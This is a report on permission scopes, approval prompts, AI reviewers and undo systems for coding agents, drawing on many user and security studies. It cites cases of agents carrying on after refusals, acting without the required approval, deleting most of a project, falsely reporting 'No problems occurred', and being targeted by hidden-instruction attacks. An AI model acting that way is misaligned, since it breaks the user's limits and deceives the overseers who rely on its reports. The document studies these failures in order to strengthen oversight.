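Wrapping everything would make the agent much less useful, because its main model can't read wrapped documents for itself. VirtusLab, which helps to develop Scala, notes that much of an agent's value comes from reading and understanding files, emails and web pages.

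### Few programs are written this way

One objection is that hardly any existing software is written in Scala, and even less in its safe form. Odersky and colleagues reply that most of the work needs doing only once. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines, which a careful reviewer could read in five hours at 200 lines an hour. Each new field of work then needs a Scala description of its tools, which is a few hundred lines for the airline or the shop. Agents can help write this description.

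They also reply that models can learn the notation from instructions and a few examples, although little Scala of this kind exists for them to train on. The low retry rates support this, at least for TACIT. The LACUNA paper suggests that the shortage of Scala in training data may explain some of its models' trouble. In *Will LLMs Help or Hurt New Programming Languages?*, the makers of Flix, another little-used language that tracks side effects, suggest a remedy. They download the language's complete documentation into the project, where Claude can consult it.

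These replies are fairly convincing for an agent's working session, but they don't help much with the program that the company ships. On SWE-bench Lite, the agent wrote Scala to find and edit Python files, so the compiler checked the Scala but not the Python. If the company's accounting program is in TypeScript, TACIT could limit what the agent does while writing the export, but the finished export would still need Deno's flags or some other boundary.

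The company could have the agent write the export as a separate program in safe Scala. The spreadsheet package would be a problem, as it was in Joe-E, because safe code can't use a package that wasn't written for safe mode until somebody writes a wrapper for it and marks the wrapper "@assumeSafe".

Scala's documentation calls capture checking "still highly experimental and unstable". In July 2026, *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* added a way for types to refer to whole kinds of capability and to exclude some of them. A company that adopts capture checking now should expect to revise its code.

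### Other languages that show effects

Haskell has long kept pure functions apart from those with side effects. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, use this separation in a system called ELBA, where a developer chooses the type the agent's program must have. If the type is a whole number, the program can calculate but can't access anything outside itself. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography, and its program's type allows it to search a publications database, fetch entries and add them to a file.

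ELBA can also control where data comes from. The bibliography file accepts only entries in a wrapper that only the database function can create, so the agent can't add a publication it has made up. The company could use the same method to ensure that every exchange rate in its export came from the exchange-rate service, though this wouldn't catch a wrong rate from the service itself.

Zhou and colleagues tested a stricter set of rules under a worst-case assumption, in which any part of the agent that read a hostile instruction obeyed it. All four models resisted all 735 attempts with the rules on, compared with between 425 and 621 without them. The rules also blocked legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, completed 351 tasks with them and 523 without. TACIT's small losses look like a favourable case by comparison.

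ETAS, a language that Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, designed for programs built out of agents, adds rules about order. A developer can write:

```
spec ReviewOnly    = +Agentic.infer & +Repo.read
spec ApprovedApply = Approval.request >> Repo.apply
```

Code under "ReviewOnly" may only query a model and read the repository. Under "ApprovedApply", code must request approval before it changes the repository. The compiler applies these rules to helper functions and other agents that the code calls. It also applies them to changes that a preview mode would only simulate, so a developer can find a missing approval step before the code makes any real changes. When the compiler can't verify the order of these steps in advance, it adds a monitor that checks the order as the program runs.

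"ApprovedApply" guarantees less than a reviewer might easily assume. It requires the program to ask for approval but not to get it. A separate line in the program has to check the answer, and a single request satisfies the rule for any number of later changes. Tan and colleagues found that their compiler enforced its rules correctly in every test, but they wrote the test programs themselves.

Smaller projects focus on making new access visible in the code. In Nexus, a language for model-written code, a function that uses the network has to declare "require { PermNet }". In AILANG, if an agent adds caching to a function, the function now writes data, so the agent has to change its signature or remove the caching. Reviewers could look for these changes in a diff without running a tool like Capslock. Neither project has evidence comparable to TACIT's experiments.

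Declaring everything by hand is tedious, and *A Language for Agents* (2026) warns that both people and agents will take bad shortcuts to avoid it. Its author has experimented with a formatting tool that adds the declarations automatically. If an agent makes a function read the database, the tool marks that function and every function that calls it. The new marks appear in the diff, but they only record what the code does and don't limit it, so a person still has to decide whether the function should read the database.

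## How well people judge permission requests

Types, sandboxes and permission scopes set many limits on code before it runs. Coding agents often use approval prompts for actions those limits don't cover. Prompts protect users only if users recognise the requests they should refuse, and in a large experiment most people approved a dangerous request.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

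Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused a dangerous command. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the commands to the AI classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Its block rate did not change with session length.

The classifier blocked 937 commands, 800 of which testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to 943.

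Anthropic had an interest in the result, as it did with its figures on shell rules. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who approves a destructive command in a disposable environment may be careless, or may have judged correctly that the damage doesn't matter. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

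The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who approved things quickly from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

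The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how developers behave on their own computers. Anthropic's analysis of real sessions from May and June 2026 avoids the artificial setting. It covered sessions that a safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and another model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

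### Why an approval rate doesn't measure accuracy

According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use and reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts a task. Neither figure measures how often they decide correctly, so the difference doesn't prove that people examine plans but approve prompts without examining them.

Suppose two developers each review 1,000 permission requests, 10 of which are dangerous, and each rejects 30. The first rejects all 10 dangerous requests and 20 harmless ones. The second rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all 10 dangerous ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%, and a perfect reviewer would have approved 99%.

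A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are bored, because automated reviewers can have high rates too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the AI reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

To measure accuracy, researchers must know which requests people should refuse and count both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Two studies from 2026 did this. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. In the experiment on standing rules for everyday tasks, Yan had one group approve or deny each of an agent's 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task.

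| Study and method | People | Requests rightly refused | Requests rightly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, one altered prompt | 1,053 | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log and the user's instructions | 20 | 67.5% | 87.5% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 59.6% | 94.1% |

People did better in the two smaller studies, perhaps because judging requests was their main task and bad requests were common. A developer at work is more like Anthropic's testers, who saw one bad request among many while working on something else.

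The studies also used different standards. Yan counted every action outside the assigned task as one that people should refuse. Of the 34 people, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't called for, and 12 let it read recent bank transactions. Some who approved the call would probably have been happy with it in real life.

### What could explain the difference

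Anthropic says people approve dangerous commands because of approval fatigue, and the fall in refusals during its experiment supports this. But the testers approved about 83% of these commands even early in a session, so fatigue within a session can't be the main reason.

Yan's results also count against a simple fatigue explanation. Participants who had written standing rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided every action, yet they approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the other group. Their own rules determined which actions they saw, so the two groups may have judged different kinds of actions. Still, showing people fewer prompts doesn't seem to be enough to make them stricter.

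Missing information better explains some mistakes. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only that request can't tell that it breaks the instruction. When the screen showed a full log and the original instruction, people approved fewer unsafe requests, but their median decision time rose from 16.3 to 38.6 seconds. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could have seen the danger from the commands alone, so they probably weren't reading closely or didn't think that the environment mattered.

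The high rejection rate for plans may have little to do with safety. A plan contains many choices, and a developer can reject it simply to get a different design. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, while 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can see the more common problem, a misunderstanding or wrong direction, in a plan.

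Several of these causes probably contribute to the difference between 39% and 3%. An experiment could separate them by showing some developers a dangerous step in a plan and others the same step in a prompt. If those who saw the plan refused the step more often, the format or timing would matter, not just the number of things to disagree with.

### Careful reviewers of code

Wu and colleagues' survey, published in November 2026, is the best evidence on whether people who check code carefully also check actions carefully. The researchers recruited developers for five weeks in August and September through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. The rest included incomplete, duplicate and rushed submissions, and five from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. The 203 developers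 lived in 25 countries, though nearly two-thirds were in the United States.

About half of them, 105 developers, said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 64 (the 61% mentioned at the start) often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. So did 65 of the 97 less careful code reviewers (67%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

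The share of developers who approved requests without examining them was lowest for reading secrets or other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet or connected tools, at 36%. The two kinds of access can do harm in combination, so a developer who examines only requests to read sensitive files is relying on never wrongly approving one.

Developers who knew about the dangers of agents weren't more careful about approving their actions. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers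 did.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without looking, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Cautious people may also be more likely both to inspect diffs and to look before approving.

The survey recorded what people remembered and were willing to admit, which may differ from what they did. It also had no question about whether they had set rules to approve some actions automatically. The 61% is not an error rate, because approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it can be a sensible use of time.

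The researchers then asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% included a request for agents that do the work reliably. One respondent wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible", and the researchers used those words to sort the other answers. Bounded means that the agent works within permissions and other limits (34% of answers), observable means that it shows what it does and why (35%), and reversible means that people can contain or undo its mistakes (19%). At least one of the three appeared in 59% of the answers.

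Only 20% of these developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions, although 63% required approval or warnings before risky ones. Without a log, a developer who approves a command by mistake may never find out.

### What practitioners look for in a request

For their October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some looked mainly at one part of the request, such as the file name. A third said they had become less careful over time.

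People mostly relied on quick signs of danger. About 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. For read-only access, 98.1% were more comfortable granting permission. Trusting read-only requests more is a reasonable way to prevent damage to files, but a weak way to protect secrets such as the bank password in the settings file.

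About 62% of respondents also said they would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative access. Such limits are easier to enforce in a permission scope than at a prompt. A developer who has decided never to share the payroll files can exclude them in advance, rather than risk approving a request for them when tired.

In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood the agent's behaviour, but almost half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. The survey answers are self-assessments, and 62.6% of respondents also doubted that agents always did what they claimed.

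Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what the user objected to. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A user who clicks "deny" might mean "don't open that password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and the button doesn't distinguish between them. Granting permission can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too.

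Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. If a tired developer clicks "allow" 40 times before a deadline, a system that learns from those clicks might start approving the same kind of action automatically, even after the deadline has passed.

### The Android studies

Earlier research on mobile phones found similar problems. Android used to list an app's permissions before installing it, and the user had to accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions*, a 2012 paper by Felt, Ha and colleagues, reported a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In both, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Among the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed.

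Felt and colleagues thought the warnings could still be useful. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. The researchers thought this minority might protect others by writing reviews of suspicious apps.

In 2015 Android began asking for permissions while people used an app, and letting them refuse one without giving up the app. Later research recorded real decisions under this system. *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* found that people accepted 84% of requests and felt comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted. In *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions on their own phones for 30 days. They recorded about 36,000 decisions, 16.7%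 of them refusals.

People refused 26.9% of the requests they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had. The difference changed the picture left by the 2012 study, because it showed that many people do consider whether a request fits what they are doing. When an app asks for the microphone as someone starts to record a message, the reason is obvious. A coding agent's requests are harder to match to a task, since the agent chooses its own steps and the developer may not know which ones to expect.

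Explanations also made people much less likely to refuse a request. They refused 7.1% of requests that came with an explanation and 15.4% of those that didn't. But Cao and colleagues didn't check whether the explanations were true, and they cite earlier research in which a significant share of such explanations were wrong. An explanation can therefore persuade people to grant a request without helping them judge whether they should.

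Even with better timing, most people didn't fully understand permission requests. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) found that only 6.1% of survey respondents could correctly infer what an app could do with all the permission groups they were shown. For example, Android's request to "make and manage phone calls" also let an app read the phone's unique identifier. The 6.1% and the earlier 3% come from different questions, so the difference doesn't show that understanding improved.

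### Handing approvals to a second model

Sandboxing reduces the number of permission prompts, as it did at Anthropic, but somebody still has to answer the rest, and many users avoid doing so. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by having a second model decide most requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which standing rules let routine actions through and a classifier checks the others before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, as an app's explanation might influence a phone user's. A separate check looks for hidden instructions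 in what the agent reads.

The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. A fast filter, biased towards blocking, first either allows an action or flags it. The model then reviews each flagged action, reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, but the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode independently and found a higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests.

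When an action is blocked, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it asks the user, or stops if nobody is there.

Codex's Auto-review applies only to actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate agent reads a short record of the session and the exact request, and can make read-only checks. Auto-review doesn't widen the sandbox. After a refusal, Codex receives an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. This addresses the problem that Salerno's interviewee described, but only if the model follows the instruction.

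Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reduction in interruptions with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found another way in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask a person in the other three, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. The researchers warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and that people have misled it.

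The two companies' error rates come from different tests, so they don't show which product is safer. Anthropic commissioned one direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried to hijack both products with hidden instructions. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. But even with no permission checks, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result is much stronger evidence about the models than about auto mode. Willison agreed that automated checks are better than constant prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden-instruction attacks.

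Anthropic made automated approval the default in Claude Code on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says it is the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with its own experiment, unless those reviews are rare enough for people to give them proper attention.

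For the invoice export, the company could let a second model answer the agent's routine requests. A person would decide only on requests to change the scope, such as access to a new folder or network host, and could spend several minutes on each. The session should stay in its virtual machine, because a classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands lets through about one in nine.

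## Designing a screen for reviewing reach

The screen for reviewing changes of scope should make each change easy to judge. Before approving a change, a reviewer should be able to say what new access it gives the code, why the task needs that access, what the worst result would be, and whether anyone could undo it.

These questions draw on design principles that Ka-Ping Yee published in 2002. H-BRS (2016), a German university's catalogue of such principles, includes the rule that accurate information must be available before an action, because afterwards may be too late. Its *Revocability* principle is that users should be able to take back a permission easily wherever possible. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied also wanted to know whether an action matched their intention, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

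### A screen for the invoice export

Suppose the bookkeeper asks for two improvements to the export. The agent changes the code and requests more access, and the reviewer sees this:

```
Task: "Include credit notes, and keep a copy of every month's export."

NEW ACCESS                 REASON                    WORST RESULT             UNDO
-------------------------  ------------------------  -----------------------  ------------------
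Converter may read         Credit notes are there    Puts refund details in   Not after someone
/office/credit-notes                                 the wrong spreadsheet    has seen them

Fetcher may make 60        Credit notes need rates   Costs 36 cents more      No
requests a month, not 24   from earlier months       a month

Converter may write        Monthly copies go in      Overwrites an older      Yes, from the
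to /office                 /office/exports           copy                     invoices

Converter may read         Credit notes give only    Puts client names in     Not after someone
/office/clients/names.csv  client numbers            the wrong spreadsheet    has seen them
```

One of the four grants is too broad, and a reviewer can see this without reading any code. The monthly copies go in /office/exports, but the converter could write anywhere in /office, including the payroll folder. It could overwrite or delete the payroll files, which nobody could rebuild from the invoices.

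The screen makes this grant look harmless because the agent wrote everything except the "new access" column. A reviewer who compares the access with the reason will notice the problem, but one who relies on "worst result" will probably miss it.

### Approving a plan or a reach diff

The company could instead have a person approve the agent's plan and its scope once, before the work starts. *AC4A* (2026) describes a permission system that can draft a scope from the user's request or the agent's plan and lets the user edit it before it takes effect. The reviewer makes only one decision but has to imagine the whole job in advance. Developers reject far more plans than permission prompts, though that doesn't show they judge a plan's access well.

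A single approval works badly when the job turns out differently from the plan, because a narrow scope then blocks the agent and the user may respond by removing the limits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of the coding tool Cursor who turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

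Showing a reach diff beside the code lets the reviewer judge finished work instead of a prediction. But the reviewer still has to understand each entry and know what is normal for the program, and the diff can't show misuse of access the code already had.

A diff can also mislead if it compares lists of permissions instead of what they allow. In AC4A, two permissions can overlap, so removing one doesn't always remove the access. If the converter had permission to write to both /office and /office/exports, a diff could show the second permission as removed even though the first still lets the converter write there.

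When AC4A denies a request, its dashboard shows the "remaining need", the part of the request that existing permissions don't cover. This helps users write a narrow grant. It may also encourage them to grant whatever is missing, since the screen presents the denial as something to fix.

### Granting access by choosing a file

Some designs let users grant access through an action they would take anyway. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, calls this security by designation and contrasts it with security by admonition, which relies on warnings and requests for confirmation. With designation, the user starts the action and so already knows why the program needs access, which may not be clear when the program requests confirmation.

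Yee's main example is the ordinary window for opening a file. Yee proposes that the window give the program an open file instead of a file name, as the command shell can do for "cat". Programs would then no longer need general access to the disk, and the user would notice no difference.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to cameras, location and other resources. An application includes a button that belongs to the operating system, such as one for taking a picture, and pressing it also grants permission to use the camera. The application can't draw over the button. The button works only after it has been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds, so an application can't move it under a finger that is already about to tap.

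The researchers examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 91 needed only access that users could grant through such actions. In a survey of 186 people, most said an app shouldn't be able to use the camera, send texts or find their location until they pressed the relevant button.

This design adds almost no work for the user, and it would suit the finished export. The bookkeeper could choose the invoice folder and name the spreadsheet, and the converter would receive only those two. The design suits a coding agent less well, because the agent may need hundreds of files that the user has never heard of. The user would have to choose a whole folder, and could easily choose one that is too large.

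People can also grant access without realising it. Roesner and colleagues suggest that a malicious tic-tac-toe game could use location buttons as its circles. Their design also doesn't control what an application does with data after receiving it. Applications get network access by default, because the researchers think most users can't be expected to approve it safely. The company would still have to write the converter's network rule itself.

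### Showing effects and allowing undo

Most approval prompts show a command, but the user needs to know its effects. "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files to see how such problems arise. The reports cover 13 products and were published between February 2024 and March 2026.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the approval prompt hadn't given them enough information, and some reports involved both. Among the 207 reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved files or secrets outside the project. Where the researchers could tell whether the user had recovered the files, 40% of cases involved permanent loss or another irreversible effect. People tend to report dramatic failures,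 so these percentages don't describe ordinary use.

Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS stores the change separately and leaves the real file alone. The agent sees the changed version and can continue working. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists the files that changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. The agent can't commit its own changes, so at the end a person reviews those that remain and either commits them to the disk or discards them.

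Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so when a command tries to open a file that needs approval, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user about that file. The answer can become a rule for that file that applies to every command.

Rules about commands are harder to get right. In one test, Codex wrote a long script to replace one word in a file and offered not to ask again about "sed -i". That rule would have let Codex edit any file in place with sed, while a rule for the exact script would probably never have applied again.

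The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of them. In the other 3, the damage looked intentional, as when a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original folder. The real files were still intact in those 3 tasks because the changes were waiting for review. But no people took part in the test, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would have rejected those changes.

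On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed 0.9 user decisions per task without YoloFS and 0.4 with it. Codex also needed 0.4 decisions per task.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested whether agents can be trusted to undo their own damage. With YoloFS, the agent reversed the changes in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and the other 35.3% ended in harm. That was about four times the rate with Caper, the paper's own system, in which a separate approver sees the effects before they become permanent. These figures seem to leave out the final human review that YoloFS provides, so they are better evidence about agents than about YoloFS as a whole.

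In the same paper, an AI approver that predicted a command's effects prevented about as much harm as one that saw the actual effects, but it blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands designed to resemble dangerous ones, compared with 1.0% for the other approver. The company should therefore run a command on staged files first, if it can, and show the reviewer what happened.

Staging still leaves the reviewer a list to read, which may be very long. In one of Zhong and colleagues' performance tests, ordinary work on Linux changed more than 100,000 files. A filesystem also can't take back an email, a payment or a password that has already left the computer.

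### Asking only at risky steps

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to ask its user. The user can set firm rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, and software outside the AI model enforces them. For other actions, a small statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, earlier approvals and refusals of similar actions, and the AI model's confidence in its own proposal. Every new decision by the user adjusts the scoring.

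In the published demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 ran without notifying the user. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also ran, but Hedwig marked them for later inspection. Only actions below 0.20 had to wait for approval. The user could later withdraw trust from one type of change, such as changes to the program's public functions, and keep the rest of what Hedwig had learned.

This design needs a reviewer who is alert when a question comes and who reads the summary afterwards. Its main weakness is the wide middle band, because Hedwig doesn't yet account for whether an action can be undone. If no firm rule forbade it, a permanent deletion that scored 0.25 would run before anyone saw it. Hedwig may also ask the reviewer too few questions when the AI model is wrong but its confidence is high, because high confidence reduces scrutiny.

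In a small evaluation, Shukla and colleagues trained Hedwig on 20 invented decisions by a cautious developer, repeated three times, and gave it two tasks with 11 file changes in total. Another AI model judged that this developer would want to be asked about four of the changes. Hedwig asked about six, including all four. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four and no others. For an invented permissive developer who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none.

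Each system ran once under each condition, and no real developers took part. The test shows that the mechanism can respond to different histories, but not that it helps people make better decisions. Before building the mechanism, the researchers surveyed 21 experienced engineers. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and only two wanted it to ask solely about risky or unexpected actions.

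### What existing permission systems leave out

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions. The systems' three main aims were little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement. About half pursued each aim, but none fully achieved all three.

Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Another two turned a user's individual decisions into lasting rules and gave users no way to prevent or reverse this.

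The researchers also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These were better at letting users change permissions, but most either asked very often or relied on an AI reviewer that users could barely inspect or control. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes ran without asking. For example, it created an email draft, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. In Cowork, an old session still had its folder access when a user returned to it, and the researchers found no way to withdraw that access inside the app. The products may have changed since.

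A screen for reviewing reach should show who or what approved each existing grant and let the user withdraw the grant there. If an AI reviewer can approve a request, a label like "Needs approval" is misleading.

### The right level of detail

A screen that shows only "uses files" would hide the payroll problem, and a list of 4,000 file names might too. In *I'm Allowing What?*, Tam, Reeder and Schechter (2010) tested 17 permission displays with 33 Facebook users. People did better when the screen listed each action followed by the items it applied to, such as "change: contacts, photos", than when it grouped the information by item. They searched fastest with icons. But how much they took in varied little between designs, so a better layout alone probably won't help much.

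Broad categories cause a different problem. In Yan's experiment, the rules for spending, sending and deleting each covered some actions that the task required and some that it didn't, so neither "allow" nor "never" was right for the whole category. The task required no private information, so "never" was right for that category, but only 10 of 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask".

One possible compromise is to show the size of each grant next to what the code used in testing. If the converter can write to 4,000 files but wrote to only one in testing, a reviewer who doesn't know what the folder contains can still tell that the grant may be too broad. This would work less well for rare but legitimate needs, which tests often miss.

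### Grants that are harmful together

A table with one row per grant encourages people to judge each row separately. Suppose the agent's next pull request merges the fetcher and the converter into one program to simplify the code. The export as a whole could already read invoices and contact the exchange-rate service, so a list of its permissions wouldn't change. But the merger would remove the separation that keeps invoice data away from the service.

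As well as permissions, the screen could list possible routes for data, such as "invoices can now reach rates.example". This would require information about which programs can exchange data and which files hold secrets. The screen might also show too many warnings, because many ordinary programs read private files and use the network. Nobody has shown how to separate the few routes that matter from the rest without knowing what the data means.

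### Scopes that grow a little at a time

Each month, a change could give the converter access to one more folder for a sensible reason. By the end of the year, the converter could read most of the office's files, although no reviewer had ever approved that much access at once.

The screen should therefore also compare the scope with the last version that somebody reviewed as a whole. For each grant, it could show when the code last used it, which would help people find access to remove. Deciding when the total access has become too large is harder. A fixed limit on the number of folders would be easy to get around by granting their parent folder.

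Learning from repeated approvals can speed up the growth. Yan suggests that a system could detect a pattern and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. This is safer than broadening access automatically, but a user who approved the earlier requests carelessly may confirm the rule carelessly too.

### Describing the purpose

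The permission "May write to /office" describes a mechanism, but the reviewer cares about its purpose, which is to keep a copy of each export. Santa (2012), in *Intention Based Authorization Dialog Boxes*, proposes asking users what they are trying to do instead of whether to allow an action, and having them pick the closest intention from a list. A bookkeeper who chose "keep monthly copies" could get a grant for one folder without knowing its path.

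Someone still has to translate each intention into permissions, and a mistake would affect everyone who chose that intention. A purpose is much harder to enforce than a path. The operating system can stop the converter from writing outside /office/exports, but it can't check whether a file inside that folder is a copy of an export. Salerno and colleagues recommend keeping what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for. On the company's screen, this would mean showing the bookkeeper's own words beside the exact limit, so a reviewer can spot any mismatch.

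### Reviewers who cannot program

Users can approve actions that go beyond the task even when the screen describes them in plain language. In Yan's experiment with people from outside the software industry, each prompt described the action in everyday words, including the recipient, amount or data involved. Of the 35 people who had written standing rules, 33 still approved at least one action that went beyond the task. People in every group reported a high degree of control, but the groups differed in how many of these actions they stopped. Asking users whether they feel in control is therefore a poor way to evaluate a screen.

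The screen may work better if it asks people about things they know. The bookkeeper can say where the credit notes are and who should receive the export, but probably can't judge whether a program should be allowed to start other programs. Someone with technical knowledge should decide that in advance. A small company without such a person has to rely on its supplier or on fixed limits that the bookkeeper can't relax.

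### Explanations from the agent under review

The agent is usually the best source on why it requested access, but its account may be wrong. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

The company could fill in more of the screen from sources that the agent can't change. The enforcement software stores the exact limit, a file count shows how much the limit covers, and the backup system has a record of which files it could restore. With that information, the worst result for the /office grant would read "overwrites or deletes any of 4,000 files, including payroll". Only the reason would still come from the agent, and the screen should label it as the agent's.

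Even a clearly labelled reason can persuade people, as explanations did in the phone studies. Reviewers could decide what access the task needs before they see the agent's reason, but this would take longer. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers would catch more overly broad grants this way.

### Testing the screen

The company, or more realistically a research group, could test such a screen with three groups of 20 developers. The first group would see the code and the scope file, the second would see the calculated facts in a table, and the third would see the same table with the agent's reasons added. Each developer would judge 100 requests, 10 of them with a grant that the researchers had deliberately made too broad. Other developers would see the same 10 requests with correctly limited grants, so that a reviewer couldn't do well by refusing everything.

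The seeded grants should cover several kinds of mistake:

- a parent folder instead of the folder the task needs
- permission to write where reading is enough
- a network host that also accepts uploads
- access that has nothing to do with the task
- two grants that are harmless separately but together let invoices leave the computer

The researchers should report the detection rate for each kind, because the average could be good even if nobody noticed the last one. A detection should count only if the reviewer identifies the excessive grant and proposes a narrower one, because a reviewer could refuse by luck without understanding the problem.

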